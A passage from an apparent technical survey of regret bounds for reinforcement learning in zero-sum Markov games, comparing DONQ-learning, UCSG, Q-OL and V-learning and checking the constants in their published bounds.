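| T^(1/3) = 10,000 | 100 million | 100 million | 10 billion |
| T^(1/4) = 1,000 | 1 billion | 32 million | 1 billion |

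No single M gives both guarantees. With M = T^(1/3), the expected regret is good, but the proof's best high-probability bound is M√T = T^(5/6).

The distinction would matter less in a one-player problem, where regret is essentially never negative except by luck, so a small average leaves little room for runs with a large loss. In a game, regret can be strongly negative, so an expected regret of zero is consistent with half the runs losing 100,000 and the other half gaining 100,000. That would matter to a designer who plans to run the learner once.

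### Checking the constants

The full bound on expected regret, with δ = 1/T, is

E[regret] ≤ DT/M + 12D√(SABM·T·log(2T²)) + C·(SABM + D√(T·log(4T)))

for some constant C. Cravic and colleagues then set M = (T/(SAB·log(2T²)))^(1/3) and state the result as

D·(SAB·log(2T²))^(1/3)·T^(2/3)

plus terms that grow more slowly. But this is only the discounting part. With the same M, the overestimation part is 12 times as large, since the product SABM·T·log(2T²) becomes (SAB·log(2T²))^(2/3)·T^(4/3), whose square root is (SAB·log(2T²))^(1/3)·T^(2/3). The leading factor should therefore be 13 instead of 1. Cravic and colleagues print the same factor of 1 in the version they presented at the AAMAS conference in 2023.

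A smaller M would balance the two parts better. Multiplying the printed M by 0.3 lowers the factor from 13 to its minimum of about 9.9, so no choice of M reduces the factor in this bound to 1.

The high-probability result has a similar slip. With M = √D·T^(1/4)/log(2/δ)^(1/4), the printed bound is √D·log(2/δ)^(1/4)·T^(3/4), which again covers only the discounting part. The uneven part adds 2√2 times as much, so the printed bound should be multiplied by 1 + 2√2, or about 3.8.

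Neither correction changes the exponents, but the factor of 13 makes the run needed for an informative bound much longer. In the two-state game, a learner that earned nothing would have a regret of 0.25T. With D = 2, the printed bound falls below 0.25T after about 97,000 steps, and the corrected bound after about 3.6 × 10⁸. The better choice of M reduces the latter to about 1.5 × 10⁸.

The diameter is also a pessimistic input here, since any known bound on the spans of h* and V* can replace it. In the two-state game both spans are exactly 1/2, whatever the discount. In general, sp(h*) alone isn't enough, but 2·sp(h*) always is, because V* never differs from J*·M by more than sp(h*). With 1/2 in place of D, the corrected bound falls below 0.25T after about 4.4 × 10⁶ steps. The following table gives the corrected bound as a share of 0.25T, leaving out the lower-order terms:

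| Steps | M | Bound with D = 2 | Bound with the span 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 16 | 634% | 159% |
| 10⁹ | 144 | 72% | 18% |
| 10¹² | 1,307 | 8% | 2% |

These guarantees are for the worst game and the worst opponent, and regret in a real run may be much lower. In the two-state game, for example, a learner that plays its two actions with nearly equal probability has almost no regret from the start.

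The high-probability bound requires T to be "sufficiently large". Its final statement omits the overestimation part because, with M of order T^(1/4), that part grows only like T^(5/8). But the omitted part has a large constant. In the two-state game with D = 2 and δ = 0.05, it exceeds the two T^(3/4) terms together until about 8 × 10¹³ steps, so it dominates the bound in any shorter run. The guarantee holds with probability 1 − 3δ, which is 85% here.

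The proof also seems to need a slightly larger logarithm. To show that all estimates stay optimistic at once, Cravic and colleagues add up the failure probabilities of T events, one for each possible visit count. But each of the SAB combinations has its own sequence of next states, so there are up to SAB·T events. The logarithm should then be log(2SABT/δ), similar to the one Jin, Allen-Zhu and colleagues use. This makes little difference. In the two-state game with D = 2, it moves the break-even point from 3.6 × 10⁸ to about 3.8 × 10⁸ steps.

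### Winning without learning that the game is hard

The T^(3/4) rate comes from the limit of 2M on ζₜ, and Cravic and colleagues use rock-paper-scissors to explain why they couldn't improve it. Suppose the reward is 1 for a win, 1/2 for a tie and 0 for a loss, so J* is 1/2 and the true discounted value V* is M/2. The opponent always plays rock.

The learner never sees paper or scissors from the opponent, so the six estimates for those two columns stay at M. In the rock column, the target for playing paper is a payoff of 1 plus γV̂ plus the bonus. As long as V̂ = M, this is at least

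1 + γM = 1 + (M − 1) = M

so the estimate for paper against rock never falls either. The row for paper then contains nothing but M, playing paper appears to guarantee M, and V̂ stays at M forever. The estimates for rock and scissors do fall a little, by up to 1/2 and up to 1, once the bonus is small enough. From then on the learner always plays paper and wins every round. Its regret is −1/2 per step, while its estimate of the game's value is twice the truth.

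The learner's estimates imply that it can win every round against any opponent, and its observations never contradict this. R-max did the same in the two-state game against an opponent who showed only heads. In a one-player problem, the learner would correct the error by trying the action. Here, some of the entries that are too high are for opponent actions, which the learner can't make the opponent play.

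Overestimates of order M can therefore persist for the whole run, and a proof that bounds ζₜ by their size can't give a bound better than order M. But ζₜ depends on how much the overestimates differ within a state, and in this example they hardly differ. Against rock, the true Q-value of each action is its payoff plus γM/2, and its estimate is at least its payoff plus γM and at most M. The overestimate for each action is therefore between γM/2 and γM/2 + 1. So |ζₜ| is at most 1, and the sum of the ζₜ over the run is of order √T, without the factor M.

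For ζₜ to be large, the learner's estimates must be accurate for some combinations and still close to M for others that come up in the same state. This can happen when an opponent plays well most of the time, so that V̂ falls towards the true value, but occasionally uses an action that the learner has rarely seen. But each such occasion gives the learner data about that action, which should limit how long the difference lasts. This is a reason to suspect that the T^(3/4) rate comes from the proof and not from the algorithm, but it doesn't prove the better rate.

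Cravic and colleagues leave open whether M = T^(1/3) gives T^(2/3) regret with high probability, or only the T^(5/6) that follows from their analysis. An experiment could at least test this against particular opponents, by running the algorithm many times with M = T^(1/3) and measuring how the spread of the regret grows with T.

### Later work

No direct successor to DONQ-learning seems to have settled that question or improved either rate, and the November 2026 review by Liu and colleagues doesn't list one. The closest progress is in the single-player setting. In *Optimistic Q-learning for average reward and episodic reinforcement learning*, Agrawal and Agrawal (2024) describe simple optimistic extensions of Q-learning as limited to T^(2/3) for average rewards. They improve on that rate by dropping the artificial discount and assuming that every policy keeps returning to some particular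 state.

Two other papers on average-reward games pursue different goals. *Distributionally Robust Markov Games with Average Reward* looks for equilibria that hold up when the transition probabilities are uncertain. Like DONQ-learning, it uses an artificial discount, and it shows that setting γ = 1 − ε/D keeps the error of order ε. *A Payoff-Based Policy Gradient Method in Stochastic Games with Long-Run Average Payoffs* (2024) has players adjust their policies directly, without a table of Q-values. It proves that play converges to a Nash equilibrium with probability 1 if the game's equilibria satisfy certain stability conditions, but it does not bound what a player loses to an arbitrary opponent while learning.

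## What a learner gains and loses by going without a model

DONQ-learning needs far less memory than UCSG or PSRL-ZSG, and less computation in large games. It is less clear whether its regret is higher, because the proved bounds for average-reward games don't clearly favor either model-free or model-based learners, and no known lower bound distinguishes between them.

### Memory and computation

In a game with 1,000 states and ten actions per player, a transition model has S²AB = 10⁸ entries, which take up 800 megabytes at eight bytes each. A table of Q-values has SAB = 10⁵ entries and takes up 800 kilobytes. DONQ-learning keeps three tables of that size, one for visit counts and two for its estimates, so it uses about 2.4 megabytes. Methods that keep values only for the learner's own actions, such as the V-learning algorithms for hidden opponents, need SA = 10⁴ entries, or 80 kilobytes.

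Leaving out the model saves a factor of about S in memory. For one player, Agrawal and Agrawal define an algorithm as model-free if its memory grows more slowly than S²A, and preferably like SA. The saving can be smaller in practice, because a model-based learner needs to store only the transitions it has seen, and after a million steps there are at most a million of them.

When there are several opponents, the learner has to treat their choices as one joint action, and Tian and colleagues point out that the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of opponents. Five opponents with ten actions each have 100,000 joint actions. If the game has 1,000 states and the learner also has ten actions, the model has 10¹² entries and the Q-table has 10⁹, while a table that covers only the learner's own actions in each state has 10⁴.

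Whether going without a model saves computation depends on the number of states. DONQ-learning solves one 10 × 10 matrix game per step, however many states there are. In a game with 1,000 states, a model-based learner solves 1,000 of these matrix games in every round of planning. If planning takes 1,000 rounds, a single phase requires as many matrix games as DONQ-learning solves in a million steps. In the two-state game, the model-based learner UCSG can need less computation than DONQ-learning. It has at most about 160 phases in a million steps, so at 1,000 rounds each it solves at most about 320,000 matrix games, a third of DONQ-learning's million.

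| | UCSG | PSRL-ZSG | DONQ-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | Model-based | Model-based | Model-free |
| Entries, with S = 1,000 and A = B = 10 | 10⁸ | 10⁸ | 10⁵ per table |
| Computation | Plans the whole game each time a visit count doubles | Plans the whole game, usually in more phases | One matrix game per step |
| Regret | Õ((DS²AB·T²)^(1/3)), with high probability | Õ(sp(h*)·S√(AB·T)), averaged over a prior | Õ(D(SAB)^(1/3)·T^(2/3)), in expectation |
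| Regret bound at T = 10¹², if D = sp(h*) = 10 | 10¹¹ | 10¹¹ | 5 × 10¹⁰ |

The last row omits constants and logarithms, so it compares only how the bounds grow. If its constants and logarithm were included, DONQ-learning's bound would exceed T here and guarantee nothing.

The regret bounds of UCSG and DONQ-learning have the same exponent in T, and DONQ-learning's is smaller when S is larger than D². PSRL-ZSG's bound has a better exponent, but it covers only regret averaged over games, and in this example it drops below DONQ-learning's only after about 10¹⁴ steps. The clearest advantage of a model is in single runs, where UCSG's T^(2/3) bound holds with high probability, while DONQ-learning's high-probability bound is of order T^(3/4). If the argument sketched earlier for a √T bound on UCSG is right, the model-based family also has the better worst-case bound.

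### Why stored counts help

A model lets the learner make better use of old data. When its estimate of a state's value improves, a model-based learner can recompute every Q-value from the stored counts, so all past visits contribute. A Q-learner has only its old targets, which contain outdated values that it can't revise. The learning rate (M + 1)/(M + τ) limits the resulting errors by giving old targets little weight, but it therefore makes little use of most of the data. With M = 10 and 1,000 visits, the weighted average is about as noisy as a plain average of 170 targets. In general, τ visits reduce noise only as much as a plain average of about 2τ/M targets would. This loss produces the factor √M in DONQ-learning's overestimation term √(MT).

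The one-player algorithm of Zamir and colleagues shows how much a learner can gain from the counts. At every update it solves the estimated MDP until the values converge, whereas earlier methods of its type took a single step. Zamir and colleagues call solving to convergence essential for their bounds, which shrink when transitions are less random. In a deterministic MDP, the regret doesn't grow with T, apart from logarithms.

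### A lower bound for both families

Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, proved that for any algorithm there is an MDP in which its regret is Ω(√(DSAT)). The proof uses an MDP in which one of many actions is slightly better than the rest, and the algorithm isn't told which.

The basic building block has two states, Low and High, which pay 0 and 1. High leads to Low with probability δ, whatever the learner does. From Low, each action leads to High with probability δ, except that one action may do so with probability δ + ε. With the ordinary actions, the learner spends half its time in High and averages 1/2. With the better action, it averages (δ + ε)/(2δ + ε), which is about ε/(4δ) higher.

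The full MDP joins about S/2 copies of this block, and only one copy contains the better action. The learner has on the order of SA candidates to test. Telling a success rate of δ + ε from one of δ takes about δ/ε² tries, so finding the better action takes about SAδ/ε² steps. If ε is √(SAδ/T), the search takes the whole run, and the learner loses about

T · ε/(4δ) = ¼√(SAT/δ)

Getting from Low to High takes about 1/δ steps, so D is proportional to 1/δ and the loss is of order √(DSAT). With 20 candidates, δ = 0.1 and a million steps, ε is only 0.0014, and a learner that never finds the better action loses about 3,500 in total reward.

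Like other one-player lower bounds, this one applies to games. It holds for both families because the argument depends only on how much information the learner's observations provide. The argument assumes no limit on memory or computation, so a learner can't avoid the bound by storing every transition.

In *On Lower Bounds for Regret in Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Osband and Van Roy reproduced a similar bound. They also found that the proof of Bartlett and Tewari's 2009 lower bound doesn't work with the standard techniques, and suggested treating that bound as a conjecture. One-player algorithms have since achieved regret of √(sp(h*)·SAT), which rules out any lower bound that grows faster.

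No known lower bound shows that model-free learners must have regret of order T^(2/3). For the game in the table, √(DSAT) is about 3 × 10⁸, roughly 1/150 of DONQ-learning's bound. Cravic and colleagues list as an open question whether a model-free algorithm can achieve regret of order √T under the reachability condition.

### Episodic games: no loss in the rate

In episodic games with visible actions, model-free learners already have the square-root rate. Tian and colleagues proved this for Q-OL, short for Optimistic Nash Q-learning for Online Learning. Q-OL works like DONQ-learning without the artificial discount. It keeps a separate Q-table for each of the H steps of an episode, uses H in place of M, and adds a bonus of order √(H³/τ) after τ visits. With high probability, its regret over K episodes is

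Õ(√(H⁵SAB·K) + SABH²)

The best comparable model-based bound, for posterior sampling in *Bayesian Learning in Episodic Zero-Sum Games*, is of order √(H³S²AB·K). Ignoring constants and logarithms, Q-OL's bound is smaller when S > H². With 1,000 states and H = 20, it is about 0.6 times as large. Q-OL's guarantee is also of a stronger kind, because it holds in every game, while the Bayesian bound holds only on average over a prior.

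Q-OL's regret bound is still H√B times the one-player lower bound, a factor of about 63 when H = 20 and the opponent has ten actions. Researchers have closed the gap for one player. Agrawal and Agrawal list a 2021 Q-learning variant whose regret is Õ(√(H²SAT)), which matches the lower bound for episodic MDPs.

The same difficulties arise in Q-OL as in DONQ-learning, but its episodes have a fixed length H. In the average-reward proof, the overestimation term is of order √(MT) and the term for uneven overestimates is of order M√T. The episodic proof has H in place of M in both terms. Since H doesn't grow with the number of episodes K, both terms are of order √K. Under the average-reward objective, M has to grow with T, because otherwise the error from discounting, DT/M, grows in proportion to T.

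### One player: from T^(2/3) to √T

With a single player, model-free learners have also reached √T regret under the average-reward objective. The starting point was the optimistic Q-learning of Wei, Jafarnia-Jahromi and colleagues, which has regret of order T^(2/3) and needs only a weakly communicating MDP. A second algorithm in the same paper has √T regret but requires an ergodic MDP.

Zhang and Xie (2023), in *Sharper Model-free Reinforcement Learning for Average-reward Markov Decision Processes*, explain why the first algorithm's regret bound is of order T^(2/3) rather than √T. Discounting adds about sp(h*)·T/M to the regret, so regret of order √T requires M to be at least of order √T. But with M = √T, the learning term √(MT) grows to T^(3/4).

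*A Model-free Learning Algorithm for Infinite-horizon Average-reward MDPs with Near-optimal Regret* (2020) reached √T regret without assuming ergodicity, but it assumed that the learner has a running estimate of the best average reward that becomes accurate fast enough. Zhang and Xie removed that assumption by reducing the noise in the updates. They split the estimated value of the next state into a reference and a remainder. The reference stays fixed for a whole phase, so the learner can average it over all visits in that phase. The short memory of Q-learning affects only the remainder, which adds little noise if it varies little from state to state.

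This works only if the reference is close to the true discounted values, which can't be learned accurately enough when M = √T. Even with one state and one action, the value is M times the average reward. After T steps the learner can estimate that average only to within about 1/√T, so the error in the value is about M/√T, or 1, no matter how large T is. But an error that is the same in every state doesn't change which action is best, since only differences between the states' values matter.

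Zhang and Xie therefore estimate the differences directly. To compare states s and s′, the learner records the payoff it collects on trips from s to s′ and subtracts the average payoff per step times the number of steps. In the two-state game with fair coins, a trip from X to Y on average takes 2 steps and earns 1. The average payoff is 0.25 per step, so the estimate is 1 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.5, which is h*(X) − h*(Y).

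Storing a difference for every pair of states would take S² numbers, so the algorithm stores only enough pairs to link all the states in a tree. It finds any other difference by adding the stored ones along the path between the two states. This makes the estimates less accurate by a factor of up to about S, but keeps memory to order SA. The regret is Õ(S⁵A²·sp(h*)·√T) for any weakly communicating MDP.

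Agrawal and Agrawal object that an algorithm that tracks pairs of states is closer in spirit to a model-based one. Their own algorithm is a simpler form of Q-learning, but it needs a stronger assumption. There must be a single state that play reaches within H expected steps from any state, under any policy. The learner doesn't have to know which state it is. In a queue, for example, the empty queue is often such a state, even though some policies never visit the states with long queues.

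The learner replaces the usual one-step look-ahead with the average of the look-aheads over 1, 2, …, H steps. Because play from any two states soon passes through the same state, each round of updates shrinks the errors in the estimated differences between states' values. A discount would also shrink these errors, but it would introduce an error of its own. The regret is Õ(H⁵S√(AT) + H⁸S²A).

The improved exponent comes with very large factors. For an MDP with 10 states, 2 actions, a span of 10 and H = 10, the leading terms without constants and logarithms are:

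| Algorithm | Family | Assumption | Leading term | Value at T = 10¹² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zamir and colleagues | Model-based | Weakly communicating | √(sp(h*)·SAT) | 1.4 × 10⁷ |
| Wei, Jafarnia-Jahromi and colleagues | Model-free | Weakly communicating | sp(h*)·(SA)^(1/3)·T^(2/3) | 2.7 × 10⁹ |
| Zhang and Xie | Model-free | Weakly communicating | S⁵A²·sp(h*)·√T | 4 × 10¹² |
| Agrawal and Agrawal | Model-free | Frequently visited state | H⁵S√(AT) | 1.4 × 10¹² |

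After a trillion steps, both newer model-free bounds still exceed T, the largest possible regret. The older T^(2/3) bound stays smaller than either for more than 10²⁸ steps. These results prove that a model-free learner can have regret of order √T, but a designer who wants a useful guarantee would still choose the model-based algorithm. Agrawal and Agrawal describe the remaining gap between model-free and model-based algorithms as significant.

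### Why the same step is harder in games

Zhang and Xie's method relies on the learner's own play to measure the differences in value between states. In an MDP, a learner with low regret must be playing almost optimally, so its trips between states measure almost the right differences. In a game, regret can also be low because the opponent is playing badly, so low regret doesn't ensure that these measurements are accurate.

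Suppose in the two-state game the opponent always shows heads and the learner shows heads with probability 0.9. A trip from X to Y now takes 10 steps and earns 9, and the overall average payoff is 0.75. The measured difference is 9 − 10 × 0.75 = 1.5, three times the true value of 0.5. The learner's regret is −0.5 per step, so its results show no sign of an error. Because the algorithm forces its value estimates to agree with the measured differences, wrong measurements could push the estimates below the true values and break the optimism the proof relies on.

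The other difficulty is that a learner's estimates in a game may never come close to the true values. In the rock-paper-scissors example of Cravic and colleagues, the estimates stay at M because the opponent never plays two of its actions. Tian and colleagues found the same effect in episodic games with hidden actions, where the total gap between the optimistic values and the true ones can grow in proportion to K if the opponent is weak. Q-OL avoids this problem because its proof compares the estimates with what the learner earned. But a learner that reduces noise with a fixed reference needs that reference to be close to the true values, or at least needs its differences between states to be close to the true differences.

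Neither difficulty proves that √T regret is impossible. The learner earns more than J* against a weak opponent, and a better proof might use those gains to offset the errors.

The approach of Agrawal and Agrawal may be easier to carry over to games, because their assumption covers every policy and could be extended to every pair of policies. The two-state game meets the extended version. Play returns to X after 1 step if the coins match and after 3 steps on average if they don't, so X is a frequently visited state with H = 3 whatever the players do. The averaged look-ahead should shrink errors in a game as it does in an MDP, because replacing the best action with the solution of a matrix game preserves the inequalities the argument uses. A full proof would still have to handle opponent actions the learner rarely sees, and nobody seems to have published one.

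### Learning from a simulator

The families differ more clearly when the program has a simulator, which returns a random next state for any state and pair of actions. Researchers then measure sample complexity, the number of samples needed to find a policy within ε of optimal. The program loses nothing by trying a bad action in the simulator, and it chooses the opponent's actions itself instead of waiting for an opponent to reveal them. A small sample complexity therefore does not bound a learner's regret in live play.

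A regret bound gives a good policy when there is one player, but not always in a game. For one player, Agrawal and Agrawal show that a policy drawn at random from those their learner used is, on average, close to optimal if the run was long enough. In rock-paper-scissors, against an opponent who always plays rock, DONQ-learning has negative regret and ends up always playing paper, which loses every round to scissors.

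In 2020, Zhang, Kakade and colleagues studied discounted games with a simulator in *Model-Based Multi-Agent RL in Zero-Sum Markov Games*. Their results depend on when the program learns the payoffs. Ignoring logarithms, the number of samples is:

| | Payoffs known before sampling | Payoffs known only afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound for any method | S(A + B)M³/ε² | SABM³/ε² |
| Model-based method | SABM³/ε² | SABM³/ε² |

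The model-based method samples every combination of state and actions equally often, then solves the estimated game. With 1,000 states, ten actions per player, M = 10 and ε = 1 (a tenth of the largest possible total payoff), it needs about 10⁸ samples. The lower bound is also about 10⁸ if the program learns the payoffs only after sampling, but 2 × 10⁷ if it knows them beforehand. With 100 actions per player, the two lower bounds differ by a factor of 50.

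A model is worth the memory it uses mainly when the learner has to sample before it knows the payoffs. A learner that knows the payoffs can concentrate on the actions that matter, but without them it has to sample every combination of states and actions, because any of them may turn out to be decisive. The estimated transition probabilities don't depend on the payoffs, so the same samples can be used for any payoffs that come later. A Q-value combines payoffs with transitions, so a Q-table can't be reused if the payoffs change.

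When the payoffs are known, model-free methods have caught up and in one respect moved ahead:

- Feng, Yin and colleagues showed in 2024, in *Improving Sample Efficiency of Model-Free Algorithms for Zero-Sum Markov Games*, that a form of Q-learning controlling both players in an episodic game has a sample complexity of Õ(H³SAB/ε²). This equals the best model-based result, and it doesn't need a simulator.
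- Li, Chi and colleagues replaced AB with A + B in 2022, in *Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent RL in Markov Games With a Generative Model*. Their method uses a simulator, keeps values only for each player's own actions and chooses its samples as it goes. It needs Õ(H⁴S(A + B)/ε²) samples, which is the best possible for episodic games whose transition probabilities can change from step to step.

For one player, what a learner loses by going without a model depends on the objective. Under discounting, Zhang and Xie report that plain Q-learning needs on the order of SAM⁴/ε² samples, a factor of M above the lower bound. In the comparison by Zurek and Chen, a 2018 method removes this factor, up to logarithms, for ε ≤ 1 by reducing the noise in the updates.

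Under the average-reward objective, a gap remains between learning with and without a model. Zurek and Chen proved that planning in an estimated model takes on the order of SA(sp(h*) + 1)/ε² samples, up to a factor of log(SA), if the program knows a good upper bound on the span. They also proved a matching lower bound for methods that fix their samples in advance. Zhang and Xie's Q-learning needs a number of samples that grows with the square of the span. For 10 states, 2 actions, a span of 10 and ε = 0.01, these rates give about 2.2 million samples for planning and 20 million for Q-learning. *Sample Complexity of Average-Reward Q-Learning* (2026) attempts to improve the analysis of Q-learning. It assumes only that the MDP is weakly communicating, while much of the earlier work also required play to mix quickly.

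## Learning when the opponent's actions are hidden

In an episodic game, a learner that sees only its own payoff and the next state can still keep its Nash-value regret sublinear against any opponent. Tian and colleagues proved this with a form of V-learning, which stores one value per state and ignores the opponent's actions. Their bound is of order K^(2/3) over K episodes, compared with √K when the learner sees those actions. Later work improved the bound for opponents whose strategies change little, but for at least one version of the method, K^(2/3) cannot be improved in general.

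### Why a model and a Q-table no longer work

A learner that doesn't see the opponent's action b can count only which states follow (s, a), and those frequencies depend on the opponent's choices as well as on the game's transition probabilities.

Suppose an episode has two steps. In the first, the learner can play safe, which pays 0.4 and ends the matter, or take a risk. A risk pays 1 at the second step if play moves to a state called Good, and 0 if it moves to Bad. Consider two games with these rules:

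- In game 1, the opponent has a single action, and a risk leads to Good with probability 1/2.
- In game 2, the opponent has two actions. One sends a learner who takes the risk to Good, the other sends it to Bad, and so far the opponent has flipped a fair coin between them.

The learner's observations have the same distribution in both games, however many episodes it plays. But game 1 has value 0.5 and game 2 has value only 0.4, because in game 2 the opponent can always choose Bad.

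Tian and colleagues conclude that a learner can't rely on exploring first and then committing to the best policy it has found. Suppose it commits to taking the risk with probability p. In game 1 it loses 0.1(1 − p) per episode. In game 2 the opponent can switch permanently to Bad, and the learner then loses 0.4p per episode. At p = 0.2 both losses are 0.08, and any other p makes one of them larger, so regret grows in proportion to K in at least one of the games.

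More data can't help, because the opponent may have actions it has never used. In *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out that such an action could have any transition probabilities without changing the distribution of past observations. Without further assumptions, the learner can't rule out any of these possibilities.

A joint Q-table fails for a simpler reason. Q-OL and DONQ-learning update the entry for (s, a, b) after each step, and a learner that doesn't see b can't tell which of the B entries to update. It could keep one entry per pair (s, a) instead, but that entry's true value would shift whenever the opponent changed its policy.

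### Adversarial bandits

Adversarial bandit theory covers problems in which the value of an action can change at any time. In each round, an adversary assigns each of A actions a loss between 0 and 1, and the player picks one action and sees only its loss. Over n rounds, good algorithms keep the player's total loss within about √(An) of the total loss of the best single action, whatever the adversary does.

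The standard method combines exponential weights with importance weighting. Exponential weights turn a running total of estimated losses, L(a), into probabilities:

probability of a = exp(−ρL(a)) / Σ exp(−ρL(a′))

where ρ sets how fast the player reacts and the sum runs over all actions a′. In matching pennies with ρ = 0.1, a player whose totals are 0 for heads and 2 for tails shows heads with probability 0.55. If the total for tails rises to 20, the probability rises to 0.88. If the opponent then changes sides, the total for heads starts to grow and the probability falls again.

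The player uses importance weighting to estimate the losses of actions it didn't take. When it takes an action that had probability p and sees a loss ℓ, it adds ℓ/p to that action's total and nothing to the others. An action with p = 0.1 and a loss of 0.6 gets an estimate of 6 in one round out of ten and 0 in the rest, which averages to the correct 0.6.

These estimates become huge when p is tiny. Many algorithms therefore add a small number to the denominator, which is called implicit exploration. With 0.02 added, the estimate in the example is 5 instead of 6, and the average is 0.5 instead of 0.6. The player slightly underestimates the losses of rare actions, but its guarantee holds with high probability and not just on average.

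### V-learning

In V-learning, every state at every step of the episode has its own bandit algorithm. Bai and colleagues introduced the method in 2020 for a program that controls both players. Each V_h(s) starts at its maximum, and each visit to state s at step h has three parts:

1. Draw an action a from the bandit's current probabilities. Observe the payoff r and the next state s′.
2. Update the value, with t the number of visits to s at step h so far:

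   V_h(s) ← (1 − α)·V_h(s) + α·[r + V_{h+1}(s′) + β]

   with learning rate α = (H + 1)/(H + t) and bonus β.
3. Give the bandit the loss 1 − (r + V_{h+1}(s′))/H for action a. It returns the probabilities for the next visit.

The opponent's action b and the random next state together determine what each of the learner's actions would have earned, so they act as the adversary in the bandit problem. The learner doesn't need to know b or solve any matrix games. The values at each step affect play only through the losses at the step before.

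Unlike in Q-learning, the bonus β has to cover the bandit's regret as well as the randomness in the next states. A player who had used the equilibrium probabilities for state s on every past visit would have averaged at least V*(s) against any opponent, assuming that the estimates for the next step are not too low. The bandit's guarantee limits how far the learner's own average can fall below that player's, so with this bonus V_h(s) stays at or above V*(s).

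With exponential weights, V-learning's bonus β is of order √(H³A/t), while Q-OL's is of order √(H³/τ). The extra factor A arises because the learner sees only one action's loss at a time. But t is the number of visits to a state, while τ is the number of visits to a single combination of state and actions. If visits are spread evenly, t is AB times as large as τ, and V-learning's bonus is smaller by a factor of √B.

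Jin and colleagues later showed that any bandit algorithm works if it has low regret when recent rounds count more than old ones. Regret is weighted this way because the learning rate gives recent targets more weight.

### V-OL and the parameter G

V-OL (Optimistic Nash V-learning for Online Learning) is the version that Tian and colleagues built for an arbitrary opponent. Its main change is a parameter G ≥ 1 in the learning rate:

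α = (GH + 1)/(GH + t)

A larger G gives recent visits more weight. With H = 10 and 10,000 visits to a state, the estimate is about as noisy as a plain average of 1,700 targets when G = 1 and of 32 targets when G = 63. The bonus and the bandit's reaction speed increase with G to match.

With high probability, V-OL's regret is at most of order

√(GH⁵SAK) + KH/G

leaving out logarithms and a term H²S that doesn't grow with K. The first term comes from noise, and it grows with G because a learner that forgets faster has less data to average.

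The second term comes from the way each target influences later estimates. Under this learning rate, a target's weights in all later estimates add up to at most 1 + 1/(GH). When the opponent's actions are visible, a similar small excess over 1 does little harm. Each combination (s, a, b) then has a fixed true value that the proof can subtract from every target, so the excess multiplies only the remaining errors. In V-OL, a target is a payoff earned against whatever the opponent did on that visit, so the proof has no fixed value to subtract. The excess multiplies the whole payoff, which can be as large as H, and this contributes at most 1/G per step, H/G per episode and KH/G over the run.

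Take H = 10, two states, two actions and a billion episodes, and ignore constants and logarithms:

| G | √(GH⁵SAK) | KH/G |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 million | 10 billion |
| 63 | 159 million | 159 million |
| 1,000 | 632 million | 10 million |

With G = 1, which is the setting Bai and colleagues used for self-play, the second term is KH. That is the most a learner could possibly lose, so the bound says nothing. The two terms are equal at G = (K/(SA))^(1/3)/H, and the regret is then

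Õ(H²(SA)^(1/3)·K^(2/3))

once K is at least H³SA. In the example this is about 3% of the largest possible loss. The best G depends on K, but a learner that doesn't know K can guess it and start again with a doubled guess whenever play goes on longer, which adds only a constant factor.

The theorem also bounds the total gap between V-OL's optimistic estimates and the reward it earned. These estimates can be far above the Nash value when the opponent is weak. For example, if each episode is one round of matching pennies and the opponent always shows heads, the estimates stay near 1, twice the value of the game. V-OL's total reward can fall short of them by only about K^(2/3), so its Nash-value regret is close to −K/2.

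### Many opponents

V-OL's bound does not depend on B, the number of opponent actions. This matters most with several opponents, because B then counts their joint actions. The earlier example with five opponents had 100,000 of them.

Suppose there are 1,000 states, the learner has ten actions and H = 20. Q-OL, which sees the opponents' actions, has regret of order √(H⁵SAB·K). Ignoring constants and logarithms, the two bounds compare as follows:

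| Joint actions B | V-OL beats the trivial bound HK after | Q-OL beats it after | V-OL's bound is the smaller until |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 × 10⁷ episodes | 8 × 10⁸ episodes | 8 × 10¹⁰ episodes |
| 100,000 | 8 × 10⁷ episodes | 8 × 10¹² episodes | 8 × 10²² episodes |

So even a learner that can see its opponents' actions may have a better guarantee if it ignores them.

The opponents' interests need not be opposed to the learner's. The benchmark is what the learner can guarantee if all the opponents work together against it. Tian and colleagues note that this benchmark is never more than the learner would get in a Nash equilibrium of the many-player game, so low regret may be an easy target if the opponents don't coordinate.

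### Epochs instead of a fading memory

V-OL's regret bound is of order K^(2/3) even against an opponent whose policy never changes. The learner then faces an ordinary MDP, where other algorithms reach √K. Tian and colleagues left open whether V-learning could also reach √K, a question later settled with a simpler version of the method.

*On Improving Model-Free Algorithms for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Yang and colleagues, 2021) divides the visits to each state into stages, which later work calls epochs. Each epoch is 1 + 1/H times as long as the one before. The learner keeps its value estimate for the state fixed during an epoch, then replaces it with the plain average of that epoch's targets plus a bonus and restarts the bandit algorithm with equal probabilities. With H = 10, the epoch that ends after 10,000 visits contains about 900 of them, and the learner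 discards the earlier ones. Any standard bandit algorithm works without changes because all visits in an epoch count equally.

Mao and colleagues studied players who all use the same algorithm. In February 2026, Liu and colleagues analysed epoch V-learning against an arbitrary opponent, with epochs that grow by an adjustable factor of 1 + η. A smaller η means shorter epochs and a shorter memory, so η plays the same role as 1/(GH) in V-OL.

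Their bound depends on how much the opponent's behaviour varies. For each state, let ν* be the mixture of the opponent's actual policies that would hurt the learner most. C adds up, over all steps of all episodes, the distance between the opponent's policy in the current state and ν*, measured as the largest difference in the probability the two give to any set of actions. If the opponent never changes, C is 0, and it can't exceed HK. With high probability, the empirical Nash-value regret, which uses the stronger benchmark W, is

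Õ(ηC + √(K/η))

leaving out the factors H, S and A.

The second term is the regret from restarting the bandit algorithm. The algorithm has regret of about √n in an epoch of n visits, and there are about log(K)/η epochs. The total is largest when the visits are spread evenly across epochs, which gives √(K/η) up to a logarithmic factor.

The first term comes from stale values. During epoch τ the learner uses V_{τ−1}, the value computed from the epoch before. If the state has become worse in the meantime, this value is too high for all N_τ visits. Over the run, these errors add up to

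Σ N_τ(V_{τ−1} − V_τ)

This rearranges to the sum of (N_{τ+1} − N_τ)V_τ plus two end terms. Consecutive epochs differ in length by at most about ηN_τ, so most of the errors cancel. Subtracting the empirical Nash value W(s) from every V_τ leaves η times the total amount by which the values exceed W(s). Liu and colleagues showed that this total is at most of order C, apart from noise.

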